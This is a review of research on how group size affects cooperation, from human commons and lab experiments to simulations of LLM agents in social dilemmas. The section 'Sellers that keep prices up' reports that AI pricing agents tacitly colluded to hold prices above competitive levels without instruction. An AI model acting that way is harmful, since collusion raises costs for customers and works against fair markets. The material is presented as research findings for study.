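Experiments with large groups also yield few observations per participant. Because members of a group influence one another, researchers usually treat each group as a single observation after the first round. Eight groups of 100 therefore require 800 people but yield only eight observations. Isaac and colleagues had only three groups of 100 at each MPCR. An experiment with so few groups may find no difference between group sizes even if a moderate one exists.

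A group of 100 is small compared with the number of users of an online service, and whether the results extend to larger groups depends on what drives them. If the gap between the MPCR and 1/N drives them, the experiments already approximate much larger groups. With a multiplier of 2, the gap would be 0.0001 in a group of 10,000, not far below the 0.003 in groups of 60 with an MPCR of 0.02. Contributions in those groups started at 26 percent and ended at 3 percent. With the MPCR fixed at 0.04, going from 100 to 10,000 members would raise the gap only from 0.03 to 0.04, so contributions should change little. If strategic uncertainty or disagreement over rules matters more, cooperation could keep getting harder well beyond 100 members.

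The results also depend on the mix of people in each group. Random groups of 100 students all contain free riders, conditional cooperators and a few people who always contribute, so the groups behave alike. Agents that share a model and similar instructions may differ much less from one another, and adding more of them would not make the mix more like that of a human group.

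## Field studies and the government of commons

People who share a forest or an irrigation canal usually know one another, talk, and can penalise a neighbour who takes too much. Students in laboratory groups of 100 could do almost none of this. Field studies can therefore show what happens when a group becomes too large for its members to keep track of each other, although researchers can rarely choose the group sizes. Capraro and Barcelo interpret most of these studies as showing that medium-sized groups cooperate more than smaller or larger ones.

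### Paying for a guard

Agrawal and Goyal (2001), in *Group Size and Collective Action*, studied 28 village forest councils in Kumaon, in the Indian Himalaya. Villagers take firewood and fodder from the forests, and a council that wants to limit cutting has to raise money for a guard. Medium-sized councils were more likely to provide this monitoring than small or large ones.

Agrawal and Goyal explain this partly by the guard's wage. A village of twenty households has to raise the same wage as a village of a hundred, because a part-time guard is of little use. A large village can divide the wage among more households, but it has more trouble keeping non-payers out of the forest, so households have less reason to pay.

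An invented example shows how these two costs produce a best size. Suppose a guard costs G a year, split equally among N households. Each household also bears a cost of c for every household in the village, because collecting dues and excluding non-payers takes more effort in a bigger village. Each household then pays

G/N + c × N.

If G is 1,000 and c is 0.1, each household pays 52 in a village of 20, 20 in a village of 100, and 52 again in a village of 500. The cost per household is lowest at a size of √(G/c), which is 100 here. A cheaper guard lowers the best size and easier exclusion raises it, so the best size need not be the same everywhere.

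Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) object in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* that this research plotted collective action against group size without controlling for other factors. Medium-sized villages might have been richer, for example, or have had forests that were easier to guard. With only 28 councils, it would be hard to rule out many such explanations.

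### Forest patrols in a panda reserve

Yang and colleagues had a better test, because a public authority had decided the size of each group. Under a conservation programme that started in 2001, the administration of the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China, pays about 1,100 of the reserve's roughly 1,200 households to watch for illegal logging. It assigned each parcel of forest to between 1 and 16 households, which could not choose their parcel or their partners.

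Each group decides how often to patrol and whether to take turns. The administration checks the parcels twice a year. If it finds illegal logging, it cuts the payment of every household in the group by the same amount. But if the households report the culprit, they keep their payments and the administration punishes the culprit instead.

The researchers asked 156 households how much they had patrolled. They used satellite maps to measure changes in forest cover on 151 parcels between 2001 and 2007. Effort per household peaked in groups of eight or nine, at about nine days of labour a year. Forest cover also grew most in groups of nine, by 15.8 percent. The fitted curve implies gains of about 10 percent for a single household and for a group of 16.

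Yang and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects of group size. Members of larger groups are more tempted to free ride, which here means not patrolling at all. But larger groups also police their members more, for example by penalising those who skip patrols. The researchers think this is because a member of a larger group has more relationships to lose by letting the others down.

They estimated both forces from 113 households in groups of two or more. Each additional household in a group raised the probability of free riding by 15 percent if enforcement stayed the same. But it also strengthened enforcement by 10 percent, and moving from weak to strong enforcement reduced free riding by 52 percent.

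These estimates support the existence of both forces but do not explain the peak. Multiplying the last two coefficients gives the indirect effect of an extra household, a 0.054 reduction in free riding. The direct effect is an increase of 0.146, so stronger enforcement offsets only a little more than a third of it. Free riding still rises with each extra household, and linear effects like these cannot make effort rise and then fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the balance between the forces shifts as groups grow, which is plausible, but this part of their analysis does not test it.

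The administration also gave larger groups distant parcels and paid them slightly more. The researchers found that distance and pay had only linear relationships with effort, so these differences probably did not create the curve. Few groups were near the upper limit, but the curve for forest cover remained significant when the researchers left out the two parcels with 15 and 16 households.

### Why the findings conflict

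Other studies of Himalayan forests reached different conclusions. Yang and colleagues list a 2006 study from India as favouring larger groups and a 2007 study from Nepal as finding no significant effect of group size. In *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action* (2004), Poteete and Ostrom reviewed work by an international network of forest researchers and offered several explanations for such disagreements.

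Researchers measure group size in different ways. Olson counted everyone who could benefit from a good, while Yang and colleagues counted the households assigned to a parcel. A village of 500 people might have 100 households, 60 of which pay dues to the forest council, so its group size could be 500, 100 or 60.

The relationship between group size and outcomes may also be curved. In Wolong, a researcher who looked only at groups of up to nine households would conclude that larger groups do better, and one who looked only at groups of nine to 16 would conclude the opposite. A straight line fitted to all the sizes would be almost flat, because the fitted gains in forest cover are about the same for the smallest and largest groups.

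The effect of group size also depends on the group's rules. A group that penalises members for skipping patrols can grow with less free riding than one that does not, so two studies can find different effects of size only because their groups had different rules. Poteete and Ostrom add that a large group may be a result of success rather than a cause. People want to join a group that protects its forest, and they gradually leave if it fails to.

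### A group that suddenly shrank

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China for about a year. Contributors in places such as Taiwan and Hong Kong could still edit the Chinese-language version, but they had lost many of their fellow contributors and readers. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, used the block as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one condition much as an experimenter would. Successful groups attract members, which can make it hard to tell whether size causes success or results from it, but the block shrank this group for reasons unrelated to its success.

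The contributors who were not blocked reduced their contributions by 42.8 percent on average. Olson's argument suggests that they should have written more, or at least no less, because with fewer people left, each person's contribution mattered more and it made less sense to wait for somebody else to write an article. In Chamberlin's model, too, members provide more when others provide less.

Zhang and Zhu conclude that people enjoy contributing to something that many others read and work on, and that they enjoy it more when the group is larger. The contributors who seemed to value these social benefits most reduced their contributions the most.

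Concern for readers could have had a similar effect. One person's reading of an article doesn't reduce what others get from it, so this is the fixed-MPCR case, and an hour of writing does more good when more people can see the result. Contributors may also have had fewer new drafts to improve and fewer comments to answer. Neither explanation rules out the social motive, which best fits the difference between contributors. Under any of these explanations, a theory that people care only about what they get from the finished articles omits much of what motivated them.

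### Rules for governing a commons

Olson expected large groups to need rewards or penalties for individual members but said less about how users of a shared resource could run such a system themselves. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied groups that had done so, comparing lasting institutions with fragile and failed ones. Her cases included mountain meadows in Switzerland and Japan, irrigation in the Philippines and fisheries in Turkey. She identified eight "design principles" that the lasting institutions tended to share, several of which help a group cope with its size.

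Clear boundaries define who may use a resource and where the resource ends. Without them, members who use less leave more for newcomers, and the group can keep growing until the members' restraint gains them nothing. Many lasting commons also limit what each member may take. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could judge that number fairly well from a family's hay, which was hard to fake.

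Monitors should be users themselves or answer to the users. Monitoring is also a public good. Everyone benefits when somebody else catches a cheat, so members need a reason to do the monitoring themselves. In Törbel, the official who fined villagers for grazing too many cows could keep half of each fine.

Good rules can also reduce the amount of monitoring needed. Ostrom describes about a hundred fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who drew lots for fishing spots and then moved over one spot each day. A fisher who took someone else's spot would meet the person entitled to it that morning. Each fisher therefore had to watch only one spot, and the same would be true with a thousand fishers and a thousand spots.

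Graduated sanctions start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. They are especially useful in large groups, where somebody is always breaking a rule by mistake. Suppose each member does so in 1 percent of rounds. If the group expels members for a first offence, it will lose 63 percent of its honest members within 100 rounds. If it warns and fines them first and expels them only for a fifth offence, it will lose about 0.3 percent. Somebody who cheats in every round would still be expelled after five rounds. Graduated sanctions work only if offenders cannot rejoin under a new name.

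### How nesting reduces the need to watch

Ostrom's last principle, nested enterprises, concerns commons that are part of a larger system. Small groups manage their own affairs and send representatives to larger bodies that deal with shared problems. In the Philippines, for example, nine irrigation societies maintained a dam that was too big for any one of them to maintain alone, and each organised its own members' share of the work.

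Suppose 512 users watch each other without any such structure. Each has 511 others to watch, and there are 130,816 pairs. Now suppose the users form 64 groups of eight. Each group chooses a delegate, the delegates meet in eight councils of eight, and each council sends one of its members to a top council. An ordinary user watches only the seven others in the same group. A delegate also watches seven fellow delegates, and a delegate on the top council watches seven more. The total falls to 2,044 pairs, less than 2 percent of the original.

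| Users | Others to watch without nesting | Ordinary user in groups of eight | Busiest delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 7 | 14 |
| 512 | 511 | 7 | 21 |
| 4,096 | 4,095 | 7 | 28 |
| 32,768 | 32,767 | 7 | 35 |

Each time the population grows eightfold, the busiest delegate has only seven more people to watch, and ordinary users have none.

Nesting works only if outsiders can tell how each small group behaves as a whole. In an irrigation system, a gauge where the water enters a group's fields may be enough. The other groups can penalise the whole group for taking too much and leave its members to find out who was responsible. This penalty is much more practical for a group of eight users than for one of 512, because accidental overuse triggers it far less often.

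The groups still face a social dilemma among themselves. With the multiplier fixed at 2, the 64 users under one council together get back only 0.25 for each unit they contribute, so even if they act as a group, they gain by free riding on the other councils.

Delegates also become more powerful as a nested system adds levels. A delegate who hides overuse can protect seven neighbours at the bottom level and 63 other users at the next level up. Ostrom's requirement that monitors answer to the users therefore matters more as the system grows.

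### Seven thousand maple syrup producers

The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers organises more than 7,000 producers, who make over 90 percent of Canada's maple syrup. Sugaya and Wolitzky use it as an example of a large cartel, a group of sellers that limits competition among its members. Each producer would gain by selling more than the rules allow while the others comply.

The federation could not detect such a producer from the price of syrup. If all producers were the same size and one sold 10 percent more, total supply would rise by about 0.0014 percent. The federation instead monitors what its members sell. It can have offenders' sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded. Offenders may also face fines and legal action, and can eventually lose their farms.

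Sugaya and Wolitzky observe that individual producers do not seem to fear starting a price war, and that the farmers, fishers and herders whom Ostrom studied do not seem to fear that a single offence will end cooperation for everyone. In both cases, the prospect of a penalty that falls on them alone seems to deter people. This is Sugaya and Wolitzky's interpretation, so the cases illustrate their theory but do not test it. Nobody has compared the federation with a similar one that relied on price wars.

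The government also backs the federation. Villagers who manage their own pasture usually cannot seize a neighbour's farm, so the federation is weak evidence that thousands of people can govern themselves without a state. It is better evidence that thousands can cooperate when an authority can measure what each one does and impose heavy penalties. In a cartel, this cooperation benefits the sellers at their customers' expense.

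### Unequal stakes and unequal wealth

Olson expected a member with a large stake to provide a good that members with equal stakes would not, and Wade's research on irrigation in Andhra Pradesh, India, offers some support. *Village Republics* (1988) describes village councils that hired people to distribute water and guard crops. Larger landowners dominated these councils and had much to lose if the system was badly run. Their fields were often scattered around the village, so they also had reason to want water to reach all parts of it.

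*Determinants of Collective Action on the Local Commons* (Dayton-Johnson, 2000) found the opposite pattern in Mexico, where irrigation societies with more unequal landholdings maintained their canals less well. Socially divided societies also did worse. In the study's theoretical model, however, some changes that make wealth more unequal increase cooperation and others reduce it.

Wealthier people do not always have a larger stake in a shared resource. A rich farmer with a lot of irrigated land has a large stake in the canal, but a rich household that cooks with gas has little use for a forest that supplies firewood. Naidu's *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, a study of 54 forest communities in Himachal Pradesh, India, separates wealth from interest in the resource and from social identity. Each of the three could affect cooperation, but not in a simple or linear way, and members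 of a community did not need to share a caste to cooperate.

A group's rules may matter more than the differences among its members. Varughese and Ostrom compared 18 forest user groups in Nepal in *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action* (2001) and found that differences among members did not strongly predict how much a group did together. They argue that good rules can overcome such differences if the people who control the rules gain from improving them. This qualifies Olson's argument, because a powerful member who gains more from the existing rules may use their power to keep them.

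Wolong provides some evidence on groups whose members differ in standing and in how easily they can contribute. Households patrolled about 33 percent more for every extra kilometre they lived from the main road, and those further from the road tended to live nearer to the forest they watched. Households with strong ties to local leaders patrolled 54 percent less than those with weak ties. Yang and colleagues think the well-connected households' reputation kept loggers away, so they had less need to patrol. If so, they may not have been free riders, and counting days on patrol understates what they contributed.

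### Groups that fail, split or attract members

Successful commons are easier to study than failed ones. Agrawal, in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, notes that the case for self-government rests chiefly on hundreds of separate studies of successful commons. If half of all small groups succeeded but only one in ten large groups did, a researcher who studied only the successful groups would find small and large ones cooperating equally well and might conclude that size makes no difference.

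Some conclusions hold despite this problem. Ostrom points out in *Reformulating the Commons* that conventional theory predicts no self-organised groups, yet many local users organise themselves successfully. These successes are enough to refute the prediction, but they are little help in estimating how often a group of a given size will succeed.

Groups can also respond to growth by splitting. Casari and Tagliapietra (2018), in *Group size in social-ecological systems*, examined hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that shared forests and pastures. The average community stayed about the same size from the 13th to the 19th century, while the region's population more than doubled, according to Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation*. Communities that grew too large split into two or more independent ones. Other large communities kept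 a single formal organisation but added layers within it.

A survey of these communities at any one date would therefore contain few very large groups, and those few might have been unusually good at staying together. Average size was also similar whether a community managed forest or pasture, and Casari and Tagliapietra found that social factors mattered more than the type of resource. They suggest that the limit may come from how many relationships people can keep track of or how hard it is to make decisions together. Wade likewise found that irrigators organised by village instead of by canal outlet. According to *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, he considered existing social ties and authority more important than the physical layout in determining the best group size.

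The resource can also determine how many people use it. *Market access and community size influence pastoral management* found that herds from larger communities in the Bolivian Andes spent longer grazing on shared wetland pastures. Larger communities could be overusing their pastures, or places with more pasture may support both more people and longer grazing, in which case the longer grazing need not be overuse.

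The Wolong and Chinese Wikipedia cases are useful because a government set the group size in both. In both, people contributed less in smaller groups, though in Wolong this held only up to nine households. But the Wolong groups were tiny, and each household could lose money if the others neglected their patrols, a penalty Wikipedia contributors did not face. No comparable study covers group sizes between a dozen households and an online community.

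### What could carry over to software agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, but some of the conditions that helped people, most clearly low monitoring costs, could apply to software. If automatic logging and access control cut both costs in the village guard example to a hundredth, the best size would still be 100, but a village of 500 would pay only 0.32 more per household than a village of 100, instead of 32 more. Lower monitoring costs might therefore make size matter much less without favouring large groups over small ones.

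Boundaries, graduated sanctions and nesting also have simple software versions. An online service can issue accounts, slow down an agent that exceeds its limit, and suspend it if it keeps doing so. It can also give each company a total allowance to divide among its own agents, much as an irrigation society divides its water. These measures all depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same principal, because otherwise a company could open a hundred accounts and get a separate allowance and first warning for each.

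It is less clear who would monitor the operator of a service. The operator sees every request, but it answers to its owners and may profit from heavy use. Users could ask for an independent audit of its logs or elect representatives to check them. The Wolong case suggests that rules from an outside authority can work if groups can organise their own patrols and escape a shared penalty by reporting the offender. Agents could follow a similar rule, as long as the operator can verify their reports.

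Other conditions depend on people living in a community. Households in Wolong probably enforced patrols because their members had to keep living next to one another. An agent that runs for ten minutes has no lasting relationships with other agents, and its principal may never learn who the other users are. A refundable deposit could give the principal something to lose, if it is large enough to satisfy the audit condition.

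The desire for an audience that Zhang and Zhu found on Wikipedia may not carry over to AI agents either. An agent instructed to finish a task has no obvious reason to value an audience, but its principal might, for instance if a firm gains customers by maintaining a tool that many others use. A larger population could then still increase contributions, but only if the firm tells its agents to make them.

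Lasting commons also had a long time to get their rules right. The long-lived institutions that Ostrom examined ranged from more than 100 to more than 1,000 years old. Operators can change the rules for software agents in an afternoon, which makes mistakes easier to correct. But users can change their agents just as quickly, so a rule that works now may soon have a loophole.

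## Experiments that vary the number of AI agents in social dilemmas

Researchers can choose how many AI agents to put in a group. Willis and colleagues believe they were the first to study language models in social dilemmas with hundreds of agents. In their simulations, larger groups usually did much worse, but several other things changed along with the number of agents.

### How the agents got their strategies

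Asking a model for a decision in every round would be slow and expensive with hundreds of agents. Willis and colleagues instead gave each model the rules of the game and asked it to describe a strategy in plain language, then turn that description into a short program. The program played the game without the model and could react to what the other agents did.

The prompt asked for either a selfish or a collective strategy, using four words for each attitude, such as "opportunistic" or "prosocial". The researchers used three small, cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and set them to low reasoning effort to save money. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game, for a total of 9,216.

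A typical collective strategy from Claude contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half the others contributed in the previous round. If fewer did, it still contributes some of the time. A typical selfish strategy from GPT never contributes in the first or last round. In between, it contributes only after at least half the others have done so for two rounds in a row.

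The agents played three games of 20 rounds each, seeing only how many others had cooperated. The public goods game used a fixed multiplier of 2. In the collective risk game, everyone received two units if at least half the group gave up one unit each. In the common-pool game, each agent took either a sustainable share of the stock or twice that much.

The researchers report results as welfare efficiency, where 0 is the lowest total payoff the group could get and 100 percent is the highest. In the public goods game, this is the percentage of members who contribute. In the collective risk game, the worst outcome is falling one contributor short of the number needed, so a group in which nobody ever contributes still scores 14 percent with four members and 24 percent with 64.

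### Fixed mixtures of selfish and collective agents

In the first set of simulations, all the agents in a group came from one model. Willis and colleagues varied the share of collective agents from none to all, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

In the public goods game, contributions among Claude and GPT agents collapsed once the share of collective agents fell to around 40 percent, and groups made up mostly of selfish GPT agents contributed almost nothing. Gemini groups did well even when every agent was selfish, mainly because Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely to contribute in the first round. The researchers do not report a trend with group size in this game. That makes sense if most strategies resemble the samples above, which respond to the share of others who contributed and so work much the same way in a group of any size.

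Size mattered more in the collective risk game. Groups did best when about half their agents were collective, because contributions above the threshold are wasted. When selfish agents were in the majority, results got worse faster in larger groups, partly because a large group is less likely to reach its threshold by chance. If each member contributes with a probability of 30 percent, a group of four reaches its threshold about 35 percent of the time, while a group of 64 does so less than once in a thousand rounds.

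In the common-pool game, groups made up entirely of collective Claude or GPT agents managed the resource well at every size tested. Gemini's groups of four did well with any mixture of agents, but a group of 64 reached only 50 percent efficiency even when every agent was collective. The stock grew in proportion to the group, so scarcity cannot explain the low efficiency, and Willis and colleagues don't offer another explanation. A developer who tested Gemini only in groups of four would have ranked it as the safest of the three models for this game.

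### When users copy one another

The second set of simulations tested which agents would spread. A population of 512 users starts with a mixture of models and instructions. In each generation, the users' agents play in random groups until every agent has played four games. Each user then compares earnings with a randomly chosen user and may copy that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying is 50 percent if both earned the same and rises to at most 73 percent if the other user earned far more. Users also occasionally switch at random. The researchers ran 2,000 generations, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the results from the last 100 generations.

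| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

With groups of 64, cooperation failed almost completely in all three games. The 23 percent in the collective risk game is about what a group gets when nobody contributes. In the common-pool game, 15 percent means that a group harvested about 2.4 times the resource's capacity over 20 rounds, when it could have harvested 10.5 times. Selfish GPT agents came to make up most of the population in the public goods and collective risk games.

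The pattern held when the simulation was changed. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four made almost no difference. When users responded more weakly to differences in earnings, the large groups did somewhat better, with efficiencies of 19 to 26 percent, but the small groups still reached 67 to 83 percent.

The number of users who give a collective instruction does not reliably predict how well a population does. In the common-pool game with groups of four, when users responded more strongly to earnings, efficiency rose to 94 percent even though only 12 percent of users gave a collective instruction. Most users had switched to selfish Gemini agents, which nonetheless preserve the resource in small groups.

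Users in these populations could switch to another model or attitude, but their new strategy always came from the set the models had written at the start. They could not ask for a better strategy after a bad run, and the agents could not talk to each other. Willis and colleagues describe their results as an indication of risk and suggest adding reputation, communication or limits on what agents can do.

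### Smaller returns or more uniform groups?

In the public goods game, the marginal per capita return (MPCR) fell from 0.5 in groups of 4 to 0.031 in groups of 64. The larger groups were also more alike, and Willis and colleagues think this is probably why collective agents did worse.

If half the users give their agents a collective instruction, a random group of four has a 6 percent chance of containing only collective agents. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion. The share of collective agents typically differs from one half by 25 percentage points in groups of four, but by only 6 points in groups of 64. When groups differ a lot, agents in the best groups earn far more than the average, and other users copy them. When groups are all alike, a collective agent still earns less than the selfish agents in its group, and no group does well enough to make up for that.

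For agents that either always contribute or never do, this is the same effect as the fall in the MPCR. A contributor's group has on average one more contributor than a free rider's group, because it includes the contributor itself. The extra contributor raises the share of contributors by 1/N and each member's payoff by 2/N, which is the MPCR. Free riders still earn more on average, by 0.5 a round in groups of four and 0.97 in groups of 64, so lucky groupings alone cannot explain why collective agents survived in small groups.

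Reciprocity can explain why cooperation might fall as groups grow. Suppose half the agents in a population are strict reciprocators, who contribute in the first round and afterwards only if every other group member contributed in the previous round. The other half never contribute. In groups of four, a reciprocator earns 22.6 on average over 20 rounds and a free rider earns 20.75. The reciprocator loses a little in most groups but does very well in the one in eight where the other three are also reciprocators. In groups of 64, the other members are almost never all reciprocators, so a reciprocator averages 20.0 and a free rider 21.0.

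More tolerant strategies, like Claude's sample above, keep contributing when a minority free rides. They withstand an unlucky draw, but they also let the free riders profit, and other users then copy the free riders.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

Willis and colleagues have run the conditions in the first two rows of the table below, and the other two are proposals. One raises the multiplier to 32, so that an agent in a group of 64 gets back 0.5 for each unit it contributes, as in a group of four. The other keeps the multiplier at 2 but makes large groups only as varied as small ones. For each large group, the program draws four instructions at random from the population and fills 16 places with agents following each one, all from different users.

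| Group size | MPCR | How groups form | Share of strict reciprocators above which they earn more than free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | At random | 30% |
| 64 | 0.031 | At random | 95% |
| 64 | 0.5 | At random | 89% |
| 64 | 0.031 | As varied as groups of four | 30% |

If agents strictly reciprocated, restoring the variety would solve the problem, but restoring the return would hardly help. If agents always contributed, the two changes would help equally, since each cuts their disadvantage to 0.5 a round. Any difference between the last two rows would show how much the outcome depends on reciprocity. Real strategies are more tolerant than the ones in this calculation, so the experiment's results could differ.

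The third row would also allow a comparison with people, whose contributions mostly held steady or rose with group size when the MPCR stayed the same. The opposite test, a small group with a tiny return, is impossible because contributing would harm the group. Four members with an MPCR of 0.031 would together get back only an eighth of what they contributed.

### How numbers weaken a threshold

The collective risk game has no marginal per capita return (MPCR), because a contribution returns nothing to the contributor unless it decides whether the group reaches its threshold. Contributing is worthwhile only if the chance of being decisive is at least 50 percent, and that chance shrinks as the group grows.

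| Group size | Chance of deciding the outcome if the others contribute half the time | Chance if they contribute 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 64 | 10% | 0.06% |

If the others contribute half the time, a contributed unit returns 0.75 on average in a group of four and 0.2 in a group of 64. In the larger group, that return falls almost to zero if the others contribute a little less often. A fair test of group size alone would have to raise the reward for success from 2 to about 7.5 in the group of 64 to keep the average return at 0.75.

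The common-pool game also has a hidden threshold, because its growth rule lets the stock last only if more than two thirds of the members hold back. That means at least three members in a group of four and 43 in a group of 64. If half the population always holds back and half never does, 31 percent of random groups of four meet this threshold, compared with 0.4 percent of groups of 64.

An agent in a large group also bears less of the damage it does. In a group of four or 64, the first agent to overuse a full stock immediately gains 2 units. If everyone holds back afterwards, the damage lowers that agent's later harvests by about 0.7 units in the group of four and 0.03 units in the group of 64. Unless the others respond, the agent comes out ahead in both groups, but by more in the larger one.

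### More agents on the same pool

Other experiments keep the resource the same size as agents are added. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), between 5 and 100 agents share a pool of 100 units, which can represent a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. Each agent privately decides how much to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to the limit of 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. A language model makes every agent's decisions, with a prompt to maximise that agent's own harvest over the long run.

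The researchers tested six existing ways of prompting the agents to reason. All six did worse as the group grew, and with 50 agents the pool almost always collapsed early. This is partly because the group can take only 50 units a round without shrinking a full pool, which is 10 units each for five agents and one unit each for 50. With 100 agents, half would have to take nothing, because agents can take only whole units.

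Some agents also reasoned badly about group size. Under two of the methods, agents calculated the amount a single harvester could take without harming the pool as 50 units, regardless of how many others were present. Under two others, agents expected everyone else to overharvest and tried to harvest first. With 100 agents, more than a fifth made one of these errors in the first round.

If one agent takes everything by mistake, the whole group can fail. Suppose each agent has an independent 1 percent chance of doing this in each round. A group of five would get through 12 rounds without such an error 55 percent of the time, but a group of 50 would do so only 0.2 percent of the time. A larger group can therefore be more likely to fail even if its average member is no greedier.

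Yuan and colleagues had more success with a prompt that told each agent to work out how the whole group should divide the resource and then take its own share. In the fishing and pasture versions, the pool lasted as long with 20 agents as with five, and with 50 agents it lasted more than half the game. Since the same model did much better with different instructions, the earlier collapses do not show that large groups of agents cannot share a pool. But the instructions did not remove the incentive to take more, and agents in this experiment could not copy neighbours who did so.

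One method had each agent try to predict the others by forming hypotheses about them. With 100 agents, the answers named 92 of the other 99 and grew so long that 48 percent of decisions were cut off or unreadable.

Experiments in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards, show a similar contrast between fixed and growing resources. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), two to four agents learned to harvest apples without destroying the orchard. In larger groups, each agent bore less of the future loss, and the agents ate everything. In a second game, apples grew faster as more agents joined, and the total reward rose steadily. The rise is weak evidence of greater cooperation, because the extra apples would have raised the total even if the agents had behaved no better.

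*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) shows that the learning rule also matters. Its agents weigh each other's results as well as their own, and the versions differ in how they do this. One version uses the average score of the others, so its response to any single agent shrinks as 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents. In a game called Escape Room, this version reached at least two thirds of the best possible result with up to ten agents but achieved nothing with twelve. Another version, whose reward penalizes inequality, achieved the best possible result with three to twelve agents. But in the orchard game, nearly every version that included concern for others collapsed with nine agents.

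### Larger populations with the same group size

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared populations of six and 30 agents while keeping the group size at six. Each group member starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability the experimenters set. Five models played against copies of themselves and against each other, and the researchers used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners.

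A larger population helped cooperation here. Suppose the risk of loss is 90 percent, five members of a group give their fair share of 20, and the sixth gives 18. The group misses its target by 2 units, so the five can expect to keep 2 each and the sixth 2.2. If the sixth had given 20, all of them would have kept 20. When these six are the whole population, the agent that gave the least expects to keep the most, so the others copy it. In a population of 30, agents in successful groups keep 20, so nobody gains by copying an agent that expects to keep 2.2.

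The calculations with real payoffs followed this logic. In the population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. At 90 percent risk, the favoured models reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random. In the population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, and groups of that model always reached the target. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came as soon as the population had seven or eight members. It did not hold with weak selection or with one of the models removed, so it is less robust than the result of Willis and colleagues.

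The two findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups within a fixed population of 512, which made groups more alike and individual contributions less important. Huynh and colleagues kept each group at six and added other groups to compare with.

Two studies of reinforcement learning also increased the number of agents. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cooperation among agents on a grid fell as they experimented more with new actions, and the decline was much the same at every population size from 900 to 2,500. All the agents shared one learned policy, however, so adding agents did not introduce new ways of making decisions.

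*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that cooperation fell from 73 percent among 10 agents to 40 percent among 30 and 34 percent among 60. The researchers suspect that gossip about an agent's behaviour takes longer to reach everyone in a larger network. A simpler explanation may be that the larger populations trained for fewer episodes. The researchers lengthened each episode from 50 steps for the smallest population to 300 for the largest, so that any two agents would still meet about five times, but compared the populations after the same total number of steps. The largest population had therefore played only a sixth as many episodes as the smallest, and it might have caught up with more training.

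### Sellers that keep prices up

Companies that sell the same product cooperate when they all keep prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two to five AI agents set prices for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs for each number of agents. All the agents used the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and had instructions to care about long-term profit.

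| Sellers | Average rounds until prices settled above the competitive level | Price compared with the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | +22% |
| 3 | 208 | +36% |
| 4 | 542 | +11% |
| 5 | Never within 1,000 | +3% |

Groups of three sellers kept prices higher than pairs did, so the decline was not steady, but groups of five failed to keep prices high in every run. The agents had no instructions to collude and no way to talk to each other. Keppo and colleagues found that the agents' written reasoning became more defensive with more sellers. In groups of three, agents wrote about matching the others' price, while in groups of five they wrote about the danger of being undercut. The researchers conclude that uncertainty about rivals was the main difficulty. Martínez-Martínez and Normann gave the same explanation for the failures of larger groups of people.

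A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choices, and the payoffs also changed with the number of sellers. A seller that undercuts four rivals can win customers from all of them, so the temptation to undercut may have grown along with the uncertainty. Still, cooperation collapsed with far fewer agents than in the simulations with hundreds, even though every seller ran on the same model and had the same goal.

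### When agents can persuade each other

In one experiment, larger groups needed a smaller share of cooperative members. *You Only Align Once* (2026) used the Red-Black Game, a social dilemma in which the agents could message the whole group. The researchers trained some agents, which they call seeds, to argue for cooperation and left the others unchanged.

In groups of five, seeds had to make up 40 percent of the members before cooperation took hold. In groups of 10 and 15, 20 percent was enough to bring cooperation to between 98 and 100 percent. The required number of seeds therefore hardly changed, from two in groups of five and 10 to three in groups of 15. The researchers' explanation is that a message to everyone reaches more agents in a larger group, and the agents it persuades then repeat the argument.

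This result is the clearest exception to the decline in cooperation with group size, but the agents could communicate openly, which Willis and colleagues did not allow. The evidence comes from five runs of each of two scenarios, with groups no larger than 15. The other agents ran on the same model as the seeds, Qwen3-14B, and may have been easy to persuade. An agent strictly instructed to put its user first might be harder to persuade, and a trained agent could presumably spread bad advice just as efficiently.

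### Do AI agents reproduce human group-size effects?

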